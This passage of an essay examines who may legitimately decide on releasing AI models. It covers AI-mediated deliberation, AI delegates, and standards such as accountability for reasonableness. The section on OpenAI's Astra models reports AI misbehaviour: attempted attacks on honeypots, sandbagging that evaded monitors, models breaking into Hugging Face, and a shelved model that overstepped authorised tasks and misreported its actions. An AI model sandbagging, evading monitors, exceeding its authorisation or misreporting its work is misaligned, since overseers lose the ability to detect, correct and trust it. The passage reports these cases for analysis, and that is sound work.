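Participants said they usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure. However, nothing depended on what they agreed. If the company's launch depended on the statement, its employees could join the groups and misreport their opinions to change the result. The machine's design relies on everyone being sincere, and Tessler and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how people could manipulate it.

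### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to achieve three things together: political equality, mass participation and careful deliberation. Familiar methods tend to achieve two of them. (A deliberative poll gathers a representative sample of people, gives them information and a structured discussion, and then surveys their views.)

| Method | Political equality | Mass participation | Deliberation |
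|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale vote | Yes | Yes | No |
| Online forum | No, organised groups can dominate | Yes | Sometimes |
| Deliberative poll | Yes | No | Yes |

Tessler and colleagues use the trilemma to assess AI mediation. On equality, they say unfairness can enter when candidates are drafted, when rankings are predicted, and when the rankings are counted. The count is the easiest to check because anyone can repeat it from the same rankings. Predictions are harder to check, and they may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. If the fifth neighbour writes in a dialect that the model handles poorly, it will keep getting her rankings wrong. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings. In the example, the fifth neighbour would only have to swap A and B.

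Participation looks more promising, because a language model can read far more opinions than a human mediator can. But a statement that a thousand people endorse could easily be too bland to guide a decision, and it is hard to check whether the model has made up some of the opinions it reports. As one remedy, Tessler and colleagues consider having AI systems criticise or debate the statement. Public deliberation would then depend on the same kind of protocol as the release panel.

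They prefer to build agreement in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these into a statement for each cluster of ten tables, and then combine the ten cluster statements into one. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But if each stage passed on only the majority's view, 216 of the 1,000 residents could decide the final statement, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters (6 × 6 × 6). This is a worst case, because the machine looks for common ground and random seating would make such a pattern very unlikely. If residents chose their own tables, however, an organised group could try to arrange it.

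The Habermas Machine does the least to improve the quality of deliberation, because its designers deliberately left out any check on the substance of opinions. If all five neighbours believe a false rumour that the model has killed someone, the rumour may become part of their common ground. An AI adviser could correct the rumour beforehand, but could also lead people towards a conclusion by choosing which facts to mention.

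Tessler and colleagues treat the machine's statements as proposals that people may reject, not as binding policy. They leave open who should train and run such a system. That question arises early in a release decision, because the company would gain from a mediator that made its critics sound easier to satisfy.

### Delegates with a budget to spend

A mediator still requires people to write, read and return for another round, whereas a delegate requires only one interview with each person. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of delegates at Google DeepMind. In the test, an AI agent interviewed each person about a policy question and then joined a written discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sent one message per round, and a separate AI system drafted the policy and revised it as the discussion proceeded.

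An initial run of 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents used invented people in place of real ones. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents representing these people already agreed. This result is a reason to be cautious about free-text agreements. Real people disagree sharply about AI, and if their delegates found a wording that satisfied everyone at once, it would probably be vague.

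Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to a task in which one person's gain is another's loss. The agents had to divide a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for instance, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. To measure how close a person's preferred budget was to the group's, they added up the differences between the two, halved the total and subtracted it from 100:

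| | Priority 1 | Priority 2 | Priority 3 | Priority 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's budget | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Group's budget | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Difference | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 40 |

Half of 40 is 20, so the similarity is 80. A high score does not prove that the person had any influence, since the group might have chosen an even split without her. But Anthis and colleagues assigned instructions to agents at random in 5,947 discussions, so if agents with one instruction end up closer to the group's budget on average than agents with another, that instruction presumably gave them more influence.

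Agents gained influence when they spoke later or when their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 did better than those built on the four other models, and agents built on Mistral Large did worse. Whether an agent relied on logical argument or on personal stories made no clear difference.

These results are a problem for political equality. If the resident's delegate uses a cheaper model or speaks first, her views may count for less, however good her reasons are. A convener could partly fix this by giving everyone the same model, word limit and number of turns, and by randomising the speaking order. It would be harder to stop people telling their delegates to be stubborn. Each person would gain from doing so, but if everybody did it, the delegates might never agree.

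In a second study, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting an AI safety budget, in random order. In one, they discussed the budget with four AI agents. In another, a delegate interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget from that interview and four invented ones.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave direct discussion 7.6, delegates 6.9 and the single AI system 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that delegates recovered 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The first figure depends on which measure of satisfaction one uses. In the table, the advantages over the single system are in standard deviations:

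| Measure | Delegates' advantage | Direct discussion's advantage | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The difference in fairness between delegates and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison favors delegates in one respect, because "direct discussion" meant talking to four AI agents rather than to other people. Participants split evenly when asked to choose between a delegate and an imagined discussion with other people.

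Participants disliked delegates even though they generally said that their own had represented them accurately, and their accuracy ratings explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction. People may therefore value taking part for its own sake, or for some benefit that the study did not measure. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that the others had "steamrolled" their delegate.

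Anthis and colleagues suggest that delegates could be especially useful when a decision depends on confidential information. A company might let delegates read test results that it would never publish. But if the resident's delegate voted for release because of a test she is not allowed to see, she could not judge whether the delegate had understood the test or whether she would have found it convincing. She would have almost as little basis for trusting her delegate as for trusting the panel.

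### Delegates that act while their users are away

In these experiments, people knew which discussion their delegate was joining. On the public website Habermolt (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*), a delegate can join discussions without telling its user first. It interviews the user, saves what it learns in a memory file, and regularly checks for discussions where it judges that it has enough information to represent the user. It then writes an opinion, ranks the statements proposed by other delegates, and may add one of its own. The site applies the Schulze method to the rankings to pick a winning statement, which can change whenever a delegate joins or a user edits something.

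Many of these opinions sounded alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. Average similarity was 0.745 when delegates wrote opinions on their own and 0.649 when they first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions were no more distinctive when delegates had longer memory files or ran on a model the user had chosen.

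The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and users who agree to an interview may have more unusual views. Still, the most likely explanation is that a delegate fills gaps in its knowledge of the user with its underlying model's typical answers. If so, a thousand delegates could repeat the typical answers of one or two models and make them look like public opinion. This would be hard to notice because the result would show a large, broad consensus.

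Users could in principle prevent this by correcting an opinion, telling the delegate to rewrite it, or withdrawing it. But of the 91 people whose delegates had submitted opinions through the site's own system, only eight had revised one. Some of the rest may have been content, but others probably never looked, even though the site sends a weekly email about the action most likely to misrepresent them. Corrections also apply only to future discussions, so a user has to find and fix each past mistake separately, which takes more work the more discussions her delegate has joined.

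AI delegates have an advantage over the hypothetical agreements that Dworkin criticised, because the user has actually authorised the delegate to speak for her. But authorising a delegate does not mean agreeing to everything it says. A lawyer with power of attorney can bind a client who is abroad, but is legally accountable for abusing that power. An AI delegate cannot be held accountable for its mistakes in this way, so the user's control depends on reading what it did, and a user with time to do that for every discussion has little need for a delegate.

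Habermolt also illustrates how hard it is to write a group statement that is both popular and useful. Low and colleagues compared ten methods on ten discussions, using two AI models as judges. The site's own method scored highest for representing the delegates' views, but only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 from the two judges for giving policymakers something to act on. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. How well its statements represented people is less clear, because they beat a basic summary in 26 per cent of clear comparisons under one judge and 87 per cent under the other. It is therefore uncertain how much agreement is lost by making a statement more specific.

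### The AI penalty

Most people invited to an AI-mediated discussion will never have used such a system, so their first impressions affect who turns up. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in a public deliberation, such as choosing topics, summarising arguments or checking facts. A human did the task in three of the descriptions, chosen at random, and an AI system did it in the other three. After each description, respondents rated their interest in taking part and the expected quality of the deliberation.

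People were less interested when AI did the task, and expected the deliberation to be worse. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. The penalty was clear but fairly small, at 0.30 points for interest and 0.29 for quality, or about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. People were especially wary of AI that summarised and organised arguments, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does. They rated AI fact-checkers about as highly as human ones.

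The penalty varied with people's attitudes to AI. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI treated the two kinds of deliberation much alike, as did people who thought AI could have human qualities such as a sense of humour. Those who worried about AI were more reluctant. This is a problem for any public consultation, especially one about AI, where the method discourages the people most likely to object.

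For example, suppose half of a town trusts AI and half does not. If 70 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second favour releasing the model, 45 per cent of the town is in favour. The conveners invite 500 people from each group, and 100 from the first and 50 from the second accept. At those rates of support, 70 participants from the first group and 10 from the second favour release. That is 80 out of 150, or 53 per cent, so a minority view in the town becomes the majority view in the consultation. The German survey measured interest, not attendance, so it cannot establish a difference in turnout nearly this large. But conveners can guard against such a difference by offering a discussion with a human facilitator to anyone who wants one, and by asking about attitudes to AI when they choose participants.

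People who have used AI in deliberation tend to be more positive about it. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which participants rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one. In the later experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants found delegates nearly as fair as direct discussion. Experience may therefore reduce the penalty. But people who join a study of AI are likely to be more open to it than those who don't, and participants with positive attitudes to AI were more satisfied with all three processes. To test the effect of experience properly, researchers would have to persuade sceptics to take part and survey them before and after.

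All these ratings measure only perceived legitimacy. They matter in practice because few people will take part in a process they distrust, but they do not show that the process has any right to settle the matter. In the example of the five neighbours, everyone might be pleased with statement A, the full release, without learning that the machine had misread one of them and so miscounted the group, most of whom preferred a trial. The ratings also come from participants, whereas the decision binds many people who never heard of the discussion.

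Ratings could provide better evidence if people knew how the procedure worked, because they would then be rating the procedure itself rather than their impression of it. A study could tell participants that longer messages and stubborn delegates win more influence, and then ask whether they still think the procedure is fair. High ratings would still not be enough to meet Estlund's requirement of acceptability, because a qualified objection from a small minority could count against the procedure.

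### The case for mass deliberation

In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore makes the strongest argument for using AI in this way. She shares Cohen's view that legitimacy comes from inclusive deliberation among equals. Real deliberation breaks down somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people, so almost everyone is left out. She argues that if AI could remove that limit, it could reduce a real deficit in legitimacy.

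Her main example is the Great National Debate, which President Macron launched after the Yellow Vest protests in France. Over two months in 2019, it included about 10,000 local meetings with around 500,000 participants, 1.9 million contributions to a government website, and 21 regional assemblies of randomly chosen members. Perhaps 1.5 per cent of the population took part directly. But retired people, men and Macron's supporters were overrepresented at the local meetings, and the working-class people who had started the protests were largely absent. The website did not let people reply to one another.

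Landemore considers two ways to do better. In one, hundreds of thousands of people share a single online discussion, and algorithms group similar proposals so nobody has to read them all. In the other, a country holds thousands of assemblies of randomly selected people and reshuffles the members between rounds so they keep hearing new arguments. She suggests that 10 to 15 per cent of the population might be enough. In France, 10 per cent would be 6.7 million people, or 67,000 assemblies of 100. AI systems could moderate the discussions, translate, check facts, carry promising ideas from one assembly to another, and detect when people have stopped hearing anything new.

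This requires so many assemblies that no country could organise them for each new AI model. A country might hold them once every few years to discuss a general question, such as how much fraud is acceptable in return for better medical advice. Landemore intends mass deliberation mainly to set an agenda for formal institutions, which would still make the decisions. For that purpose, it has a clear advantage over the release panel because many of the people who would bear the risks could say which risks they care about before anyone wrote the question.

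In her proposal, AI helps people talk to each other. She rejects a system that only collects written opinions and combines them into a policy, citing early work at DeepMind as an example. Such a system might describe public opinion more accurately than a poll, but in her view it leaves out the exchange of reasons that is supposed to create legitimacy.

### Agreement without an exchange of reasons

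The objection applies only partly to the Habermas Machine. Participants never speak to each other, and the machine selects statements by predicting what they will like. But they do read a statement that combines their neighbours' views with their own, criticise it, and sometimes change their minds. This is more than adding up opinions, though less than a discussion, because nobody has to answer anyone else. If the resident writes that fraudsters will copy her voice, the revised statement may mention "concerns about misuse", and she will never learn whether her neighbours had a reply.

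Delegates are more vulnerable because their arguments persuade other agents, while the people they represent are absent. Low and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences as well as combine them, but leave open whether delegates can achieve this. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people's preferred budgets moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points after they used a delegate, compared with 15.4 after direct discussion, so delegates do seem to have some influence on people. But people can change their minds after reading a result, or after thinking about the subject for the first time, without understanding the reasons behind the result.

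A defender could point out that representatives in parliament also deliberate while their voters are at work. But a voter can question her representative in public, and the representative has to live under the laws that result.

### Procedures that nobody can rerun

Davide Grossi's *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* raises an objection to both mediators and delegates. For a decision to be transparent, others should be able to repeat the steps that led to it, but in practice nobody can do that for the output of a large language model, which depends on an enormous number of hidden parameters. Grossi concludes that a computation people cannot repeat cannot be justified to them, and that this may undermine the legitimacy of high-stakes decisions.

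This seems too strict as a general rule. Nobody can rerun a human mediator's thoughts either, and people accept a mediator's draft because they can compare it with what they said and reject it. A group of five using the Habermas Machine can likewise read one another's paragraphs, if everyone agrees to share them, and see whether the statement is fair.

Grossi's objection is much stronger when a thousand people take part, because none of them can read everything the others wrote. The safest response is to use predictions only to choose a shortlist, and then have people cast real votes on it. Anyone could then recount the votes, although the drafting would still be impossible to repeat. Conveners could also let any sufficiently large group of participants add a statement to the shortlist, so that a bad prediction wouldn't exclude an option such as the trial.

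### Whether people are owed a human hearing

Pressly (2026), in *Talk to a Human . . .Speak to a Human*, argues that an AI agent cannot be a partner in democratic deliberation, however well it reasons. Partners have equal standing, are accountable to one another, live with the same laws, and could in principle have been born in each other's position. None of this holds between a person and an AI agent, which faces no legal punishment and which the person can switch off. Citizens who take each other's reasons seriously also express respect for each other as equals, and a machine cannot give or receive that respect.

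Pressly accepts that AI may be good at collecting and analysing what citizens say. The argument therefore counts most heavily against discussions in which AI agents replace other people, including the "direct discussion" in the DeepMind study, and less against a mediator that carries messages between humans. But Pressly worries that even as an aid, AI could make people less patient with fellow citizens who are slow, rude or confused, and less able to judge arguments for themselves. The evidence for this is still indirect, and includes a study in which students who wrote essays with a language model became less inclined to question what it produced.

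One can also argue from this that people are owed a hearing by a human being when a decision puts them at serious risk. The resident wants the panel to receive accurate data about her fears, but she also wants someone with the power to change the decision to listen to her and answer, which even a perfect summary would not give her.

Yet a human hearing for everyone is impossible in a country of millions, and traditional consultations often offer only the appearance of one. Landemore says it is unknown whether any member of the French government read the contributions to the website. An AI system that reads every message and finds the forty distinct objections among them would be an improvement, provided that a named official then has to answer each objection in public. People who raised an objection that nobody had considered could be invited to present it in person. This use of AI would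 raise the resident's chance of a human hearing to a reasonable level.

### Conflicts that a consensus would hide

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han raise a different problem, which is that tools for finding consensus leave out some of the conflict in politics. The resident and the company have conflicting interests, not only a misunderstanding. If the company delays the release until banks have prepared, it loses money, but if it releases sooner, some of her neighbours will lose their savings. Both sides could support a statement that everyone should "balance innovation with safety" without settling who bears the loss.

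Private mediation may also weaken the side that depends on numbers. A thousand people who each send an opinion to an AI mediator may never discover how many of them share a grievance. If they met, they could choose a spokesperson, organise a boycott or demand an independent debater. Fung would allow these kinds of pressure when persuasion fails, and the company needs them much less because it is already organised.

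Tessler and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say that a mediator need not aim for full agreement and could instead report what a group agrees on and where it disagrees. Asked to do so, it might write:

> We agree that the company should compensate victims of fraud. We disagree about when it should release the model: 620 of us want to wait until the banks are ready, and 380 want it released now, mostly because they or a relative are waiting for medical advice.

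A panel could learn much more from this statement than from a call for balance, because it identifies the conflict and gives each side a reason to seek out the people who agree with it. The company may well prefer the vaguer call for balance, so it should not write the mediator's instructions.

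## Who may decide on deployment, and by what standard

The release panel is hypothetical. In practice, the company that built a model usually decides whether to release it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of the month.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

Astra was a hard case because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard for release under its Preparedness Framework, which is an internal policy (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI released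 the model two days later.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal report on the safeguards to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran many of the tests and judged the results, and it also earns money from the product.

The leadership had much better evidence than the panel of twelve. OpenAI had given Astra the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted "honeypots", which give a model an opening to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but never broke into a fully hardened target.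 Four private firms also searched for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, partly because it has more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model can hide what it is doing. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

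OpenAI did slow Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said on 7 August that it could not rule out critical capabilities, expanded its testing, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had already paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. But it released Astra less than four weeks after the August warning, and some outside testers may have had only days. The software vendor MindStudio reports on its blog, a weak source, that the research group Apollo had roughly three days to evaluate Astra. If that is correct, Apollo's professional evaluators had about one day more than the panel of twelve.

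OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report because the full version could help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, and it would apply to any decision-maker, but the public cannot check the main document behind the decision.

Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* mentions a public consultation or a debate between AI systems, but AI did assist with oversight in other ways. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. AI classifiers now monitor Astra for unauthorised behaviour while people use it.

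OpenAI also avoided the yes-or-no question that the panel faced. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying customers were to get it within days. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking features. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a working demonstration of an exploit under its ordinary safeguards, and 92 per cent under the settings for vetted security professionals. Releasing Astra therefore involves several decisions about who may use it for what.

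Decisions about deployment continued after the release on 3 September. On 29 September, OpenAI updated the system card with an appendix covering "dots", which are always-on agents powered by Astra. Someone who was content with the release of a chatbot may feel differently about an always-on agent.

A company can also decide against deployment, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within the tasks that users had authorised and on telling them accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It was also more capable than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help,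 according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek article that relays The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had planned an October launch, and it announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products.

OpenAI's decision to scrap the release is evidence against the suspicion that a company will always find its own product safe. But it is hard to interpret, because Rai's article does not report who decided, what score would have met the bar, or how far the model fell short. OpenAI may also have had selfish reasons for caution, as scrutiny of the company has grown since the Hugging Face break-in, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. If its leaders had quietly lowered the bar instead, outsiders could not easily have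 found out.

Both decisions may well have been correct. But a hospital whose records an attacker could steal with Astra's help has the same complaint as the resident: it bears part of the risk and had no say in how much risk was acceptable.

### What outsiders can do about a release

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over these models. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply.

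However, the Act does not require a company to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model, so the Commission will probably act mostly on models already in use. That may be soon enough for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can switch it off. It would be too late for a model whose weights thousands of people have copied. The Commission's powers also depend on the European market, so they protect a resident of Ohio only if the company makes the same changes everywhere.

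American companies have mostly made promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

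An embedded evaluator could read what the public cannot, including the parts of a safeguards report that would help attackers. How much this access helps depends on what she may do next. If she can only advise the leadership, she has roughly the same power as the Safety Advisory Group. If she can publish a warning before the launch, customers, regulators and journalists can act on it. If she can delay the launch, the company no longer decides alone. The pledges would matter much more to the resident if they specified which of these powers the company had accepted.

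### Consultations by AI companies

AI companies have also asked members of the public for their views. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to grade such exercises with its Democracy Levels, which measure how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process, meaning one that treats participants as equals at an essential stage of the decision. The last column applies the levels to the release of a new model.

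| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Citizens make recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect by default | The company can veto the citizens' decision, but only by a procedure or on grounds fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must follow the citizens' verdict if that is feasible |
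| L4 | Starts automatically and binds | Every new model above a certain capability goes to a panel |
| L5 | Also governs the process itself | Democratic bodies decide when panels meet and how they work |

The best-known exercise is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults. The participants proposed principles for a chatbot to follow and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some of the principles and trained a research model on the result. Although it had no obligation to use any of the principles, it later used one, about people with disabilities, in training a model that it released.

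Ovadya and colleagues think this arguably moved Anthropic from L0 to L1. The participants could have had far more power while answering the same questions. Ovadya and colleagues add that the exercise could have been L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could reject them, and L3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt them.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme also began in 2023. It gave ten teams $100,000 each to design and test ways of asking the public what rules AI systems should follow. Each team recruited its own participants, so the programme had no single sample and reached no single decision. OpenAI said at the start that it did not intend the experiments to be binding. Afterwards it formed a team to develop the ideas, and in 2025 it reported changing some of its rules for model behaviour after surveying about 1,000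 people. By the definitions in the table, this is L1 at most.

Meta's Community Forums on AI aim for representative participants but only inform its policies, so Ovadya and colleagues place them at L1. Its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, reaches L4 because Meta regularly has to follow its rulings. But the board was not designed to represent the public, and its advice on broader policies does not bind Meta. The board shows that a large company can accept binding decisions from outsiders. It is a weaker precedent for release decisions, because Meta gives up very little when it loses a case and has to, for example, restore a deleted post.

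A process can reach a high level and still be bad. Ovadya and colleagues warn that if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, a binding process may bind everyone to a poor decision. They therefore assess quality separately, asking, for instance, whether the process resists manipulation, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether its output is specific enough to carry out. The panel of twelve would score badly on most of these criteria, so giving it more power before fixing these weaknesses would be a mistake.

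Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes public deliberation, has a more basic doubt about consultations that AI companies commission. As demnext reports in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she points out that the companies choose the questions and can ignore the answers. She also criticises narrow samples and the filtering out of people who know little about AI. That filter would exclude many of the people most at risk in the running example, such as elderly victims of fraud who have never used a chatbot. Chwalisz asks whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can be genuine oversight, or whether the organisation is only seeking legitimacy.

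The exercises by Anthropic and OpenAI covered how a model should behave but not whether to release one, although people outside the company have the strongest claim to a say in release decisions. Ovadya and colleagues see the best case for sharing power when a decision burdens third parties, when they cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. The resident cannot opt out, because a fraudster can copy her voice even if she never uses the model, and 200 serious frauds a day is a large effect.

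### Standards for imperfect institutions

Even an L4 panel with excellent members would fall far short of Cohen's ideal. Some political philosophers have asked when an institution is good enough for people to respect its decisions, rather than how closely it resembles a perfect one.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), were thinking of bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which no electorate chooses directly and whose proper goals people dispute. Besides the continuing consent of democratic states, they propose three criteria:

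- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution does not persist in serious injustice, such as violating basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It produces benefits that people would otherwise lack. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a much better alternative is feasible and would not cost too much to adopt.
- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct does not depart badly and persistently from the procedures and goals it proclaims.

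Outsiders cannot apply these criteria without reliable information, so Buchanan and Keohane also want institutions to be open enough for others to check them and challenge their goals.

By this standard, OpenAI's strongest claim to legitimacy is its institutional integrity. It published a framework, rated its own product Critical under that framework, and later held back a model that failed its tests. But integrity only depends on whether an institution does what it promised, so a company that honestly applied a much lower bar would have just as much integrity. Comparative benefit is more demanding, because it requires that no other feasible arrangement would do much better than leaving the decision to OpenAI's leadership.

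Norman Daniels and James Sabin began with a case that is closer to a release decision. An American health insurer, usually a private company, has to decide which new treatments it will pay for. Reasonable people disagree about how to weigh a small chance of saving one patient against cheaper care for many, and no agreed principle settles the matter. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), Daniels and Sabin argue that the insurer can still be "accountable for reasonableness" if it meets four conditions:

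1. Publicity: it makes its decisions and the reasons for them public.
2. Relevance: those reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, even if they would weigh them differently.
3. Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the insurer can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: some form of regulation, voluntary or public, ensures that it meets the other three.

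"The banks need three months to prepare" is a relevant reason for delaying a release, but the resident has no cause to accept "our competitor launches on Thursday" as a reason. Jain's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would easily meet this standard, since almost everyone can see why it matters that a model tells the truth about its actions.

Publicity also makes it harder to treat similar cases differently. When an insurer publishes its reasons, its past decisions become precedents, and it has to explain any departure from them. If OpenAI published how much deception was too much for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could check whether the next model met the same standard.

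Philip Pettit is more concerned with power. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere in her life at will, whether or not he uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. On this view, OpenAI's restraint in September is welcome but does not solve the problem, because people outside the company still depend on its goodwill. Pettit thinks they must be able to contest each decision, though they need not consent to it. Contesting a decision requires grounds for objecting, a channel for raising the objection, and a forum that will hear it impartially.

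Daniels and Sabin's list therefore might not secure what he asks for. An insurer could publish sensible reasons and allow appeals, yet choose everyone who hears the appeals. Patients would get a better explanation than before but would still be in the insurer's power.

### Two panels for one model

To see what these standards require in practice, suppose the company could send its new model to either of two panels. Each panel has twelve members, reads an AI debate, and votes eight to four for release.

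| | Company panel | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the judges | The company | A public convener, who draws names by lot |
| Who writes the question | The company | The convener, after anyone has been able to propose wordings |
| Who supplies the debaters | The company | An outside body with no stake in the release |
| What the public sees | The verdict | The verdict, the reasons, and all evidence except what would help attackers |
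| How to appeal | Nobody can | Within 30 days, to a second panel that can suspend the release |
| How long approval lasts | Indefinitely | Six months, or until use reaches 5 million conversations a day |

If the release turns out well, both panels were right. Buchanan and Keohane would still doubt the company panel's legitimacy, because the independent panel is a feasible and probably much better alternative. The company panel also fails the integrity standard if the company calls it "independent", because the company would be claiming a procedure it doesn't follow. It would pass if the company admitted that it picked the twelve advisers and chose the question they were asked, so meeting this standard establishes little on its own.

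The company panel meets none of Daniels and Sabin's conditions. Its members may have voted for good reasons, but nobody publishes those reasons, so nobody can tell whether they were relevant. Publishing them would be the easiest improvement. But the company could still replace any judge whose written reasons were awkward for it, so Pettit's objection would remain.

Under the independent panel, the resident has grounds to object, because she can read that the members expect 200 serious frauds a day once the model is in full use. She can take her objection to a second panel, which has no loyalty to the first and would have to consider her evidence. She may still lose, but she will have had a chance to answer the argument against her before people the company did not choose.

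The expiry date may protect her more than the appeal does. At the forecast rate, 5 million conversations a day with the new model would lead to about 50 frauds, compared with 40 a day from the current model. The approval lapses at that point, and a panel has to review it using actual fraud figures before use can grow to 20 million conversations and a forecast 200 frauds a day. If the true rate is three times the forecast, the panel will see 150 frauds a day and can stop the model well before the number reaches 600.

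An expiry date also lets the convener accept a somewhat less accurate panel, since a mistaken approval does less harm if it lapses. An expiry date does not help if the company publishes the model's weights, so the convener would then need much stronger evidence at the start.

On the Democracy Levels, the independent panel could be anywhere from L1 to L4. It is at L4 if the law requires every new model to go before the panel and makes its verdict binding. It is at L1 if the company can disregard the verdict and launch anyway, however well the members reasoned. The company panel barely qualifies for the scale, because a group the company picked is not a democratic process.

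The independent panel also has weaknesses, the most serious of which concerns its convener. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, finds that public institutions largely lack the technical staff to buy, test or govern AI tools for deliberation, so they depend on private suppliers. They often waive their right to audit these tools or use it badly. The tools also lack an established international standard like the one for monitoring elections. A small public convener might therefore rent its debaters from the company under review, or from that company's main competitor, and lack the skill to notice a bias in either.

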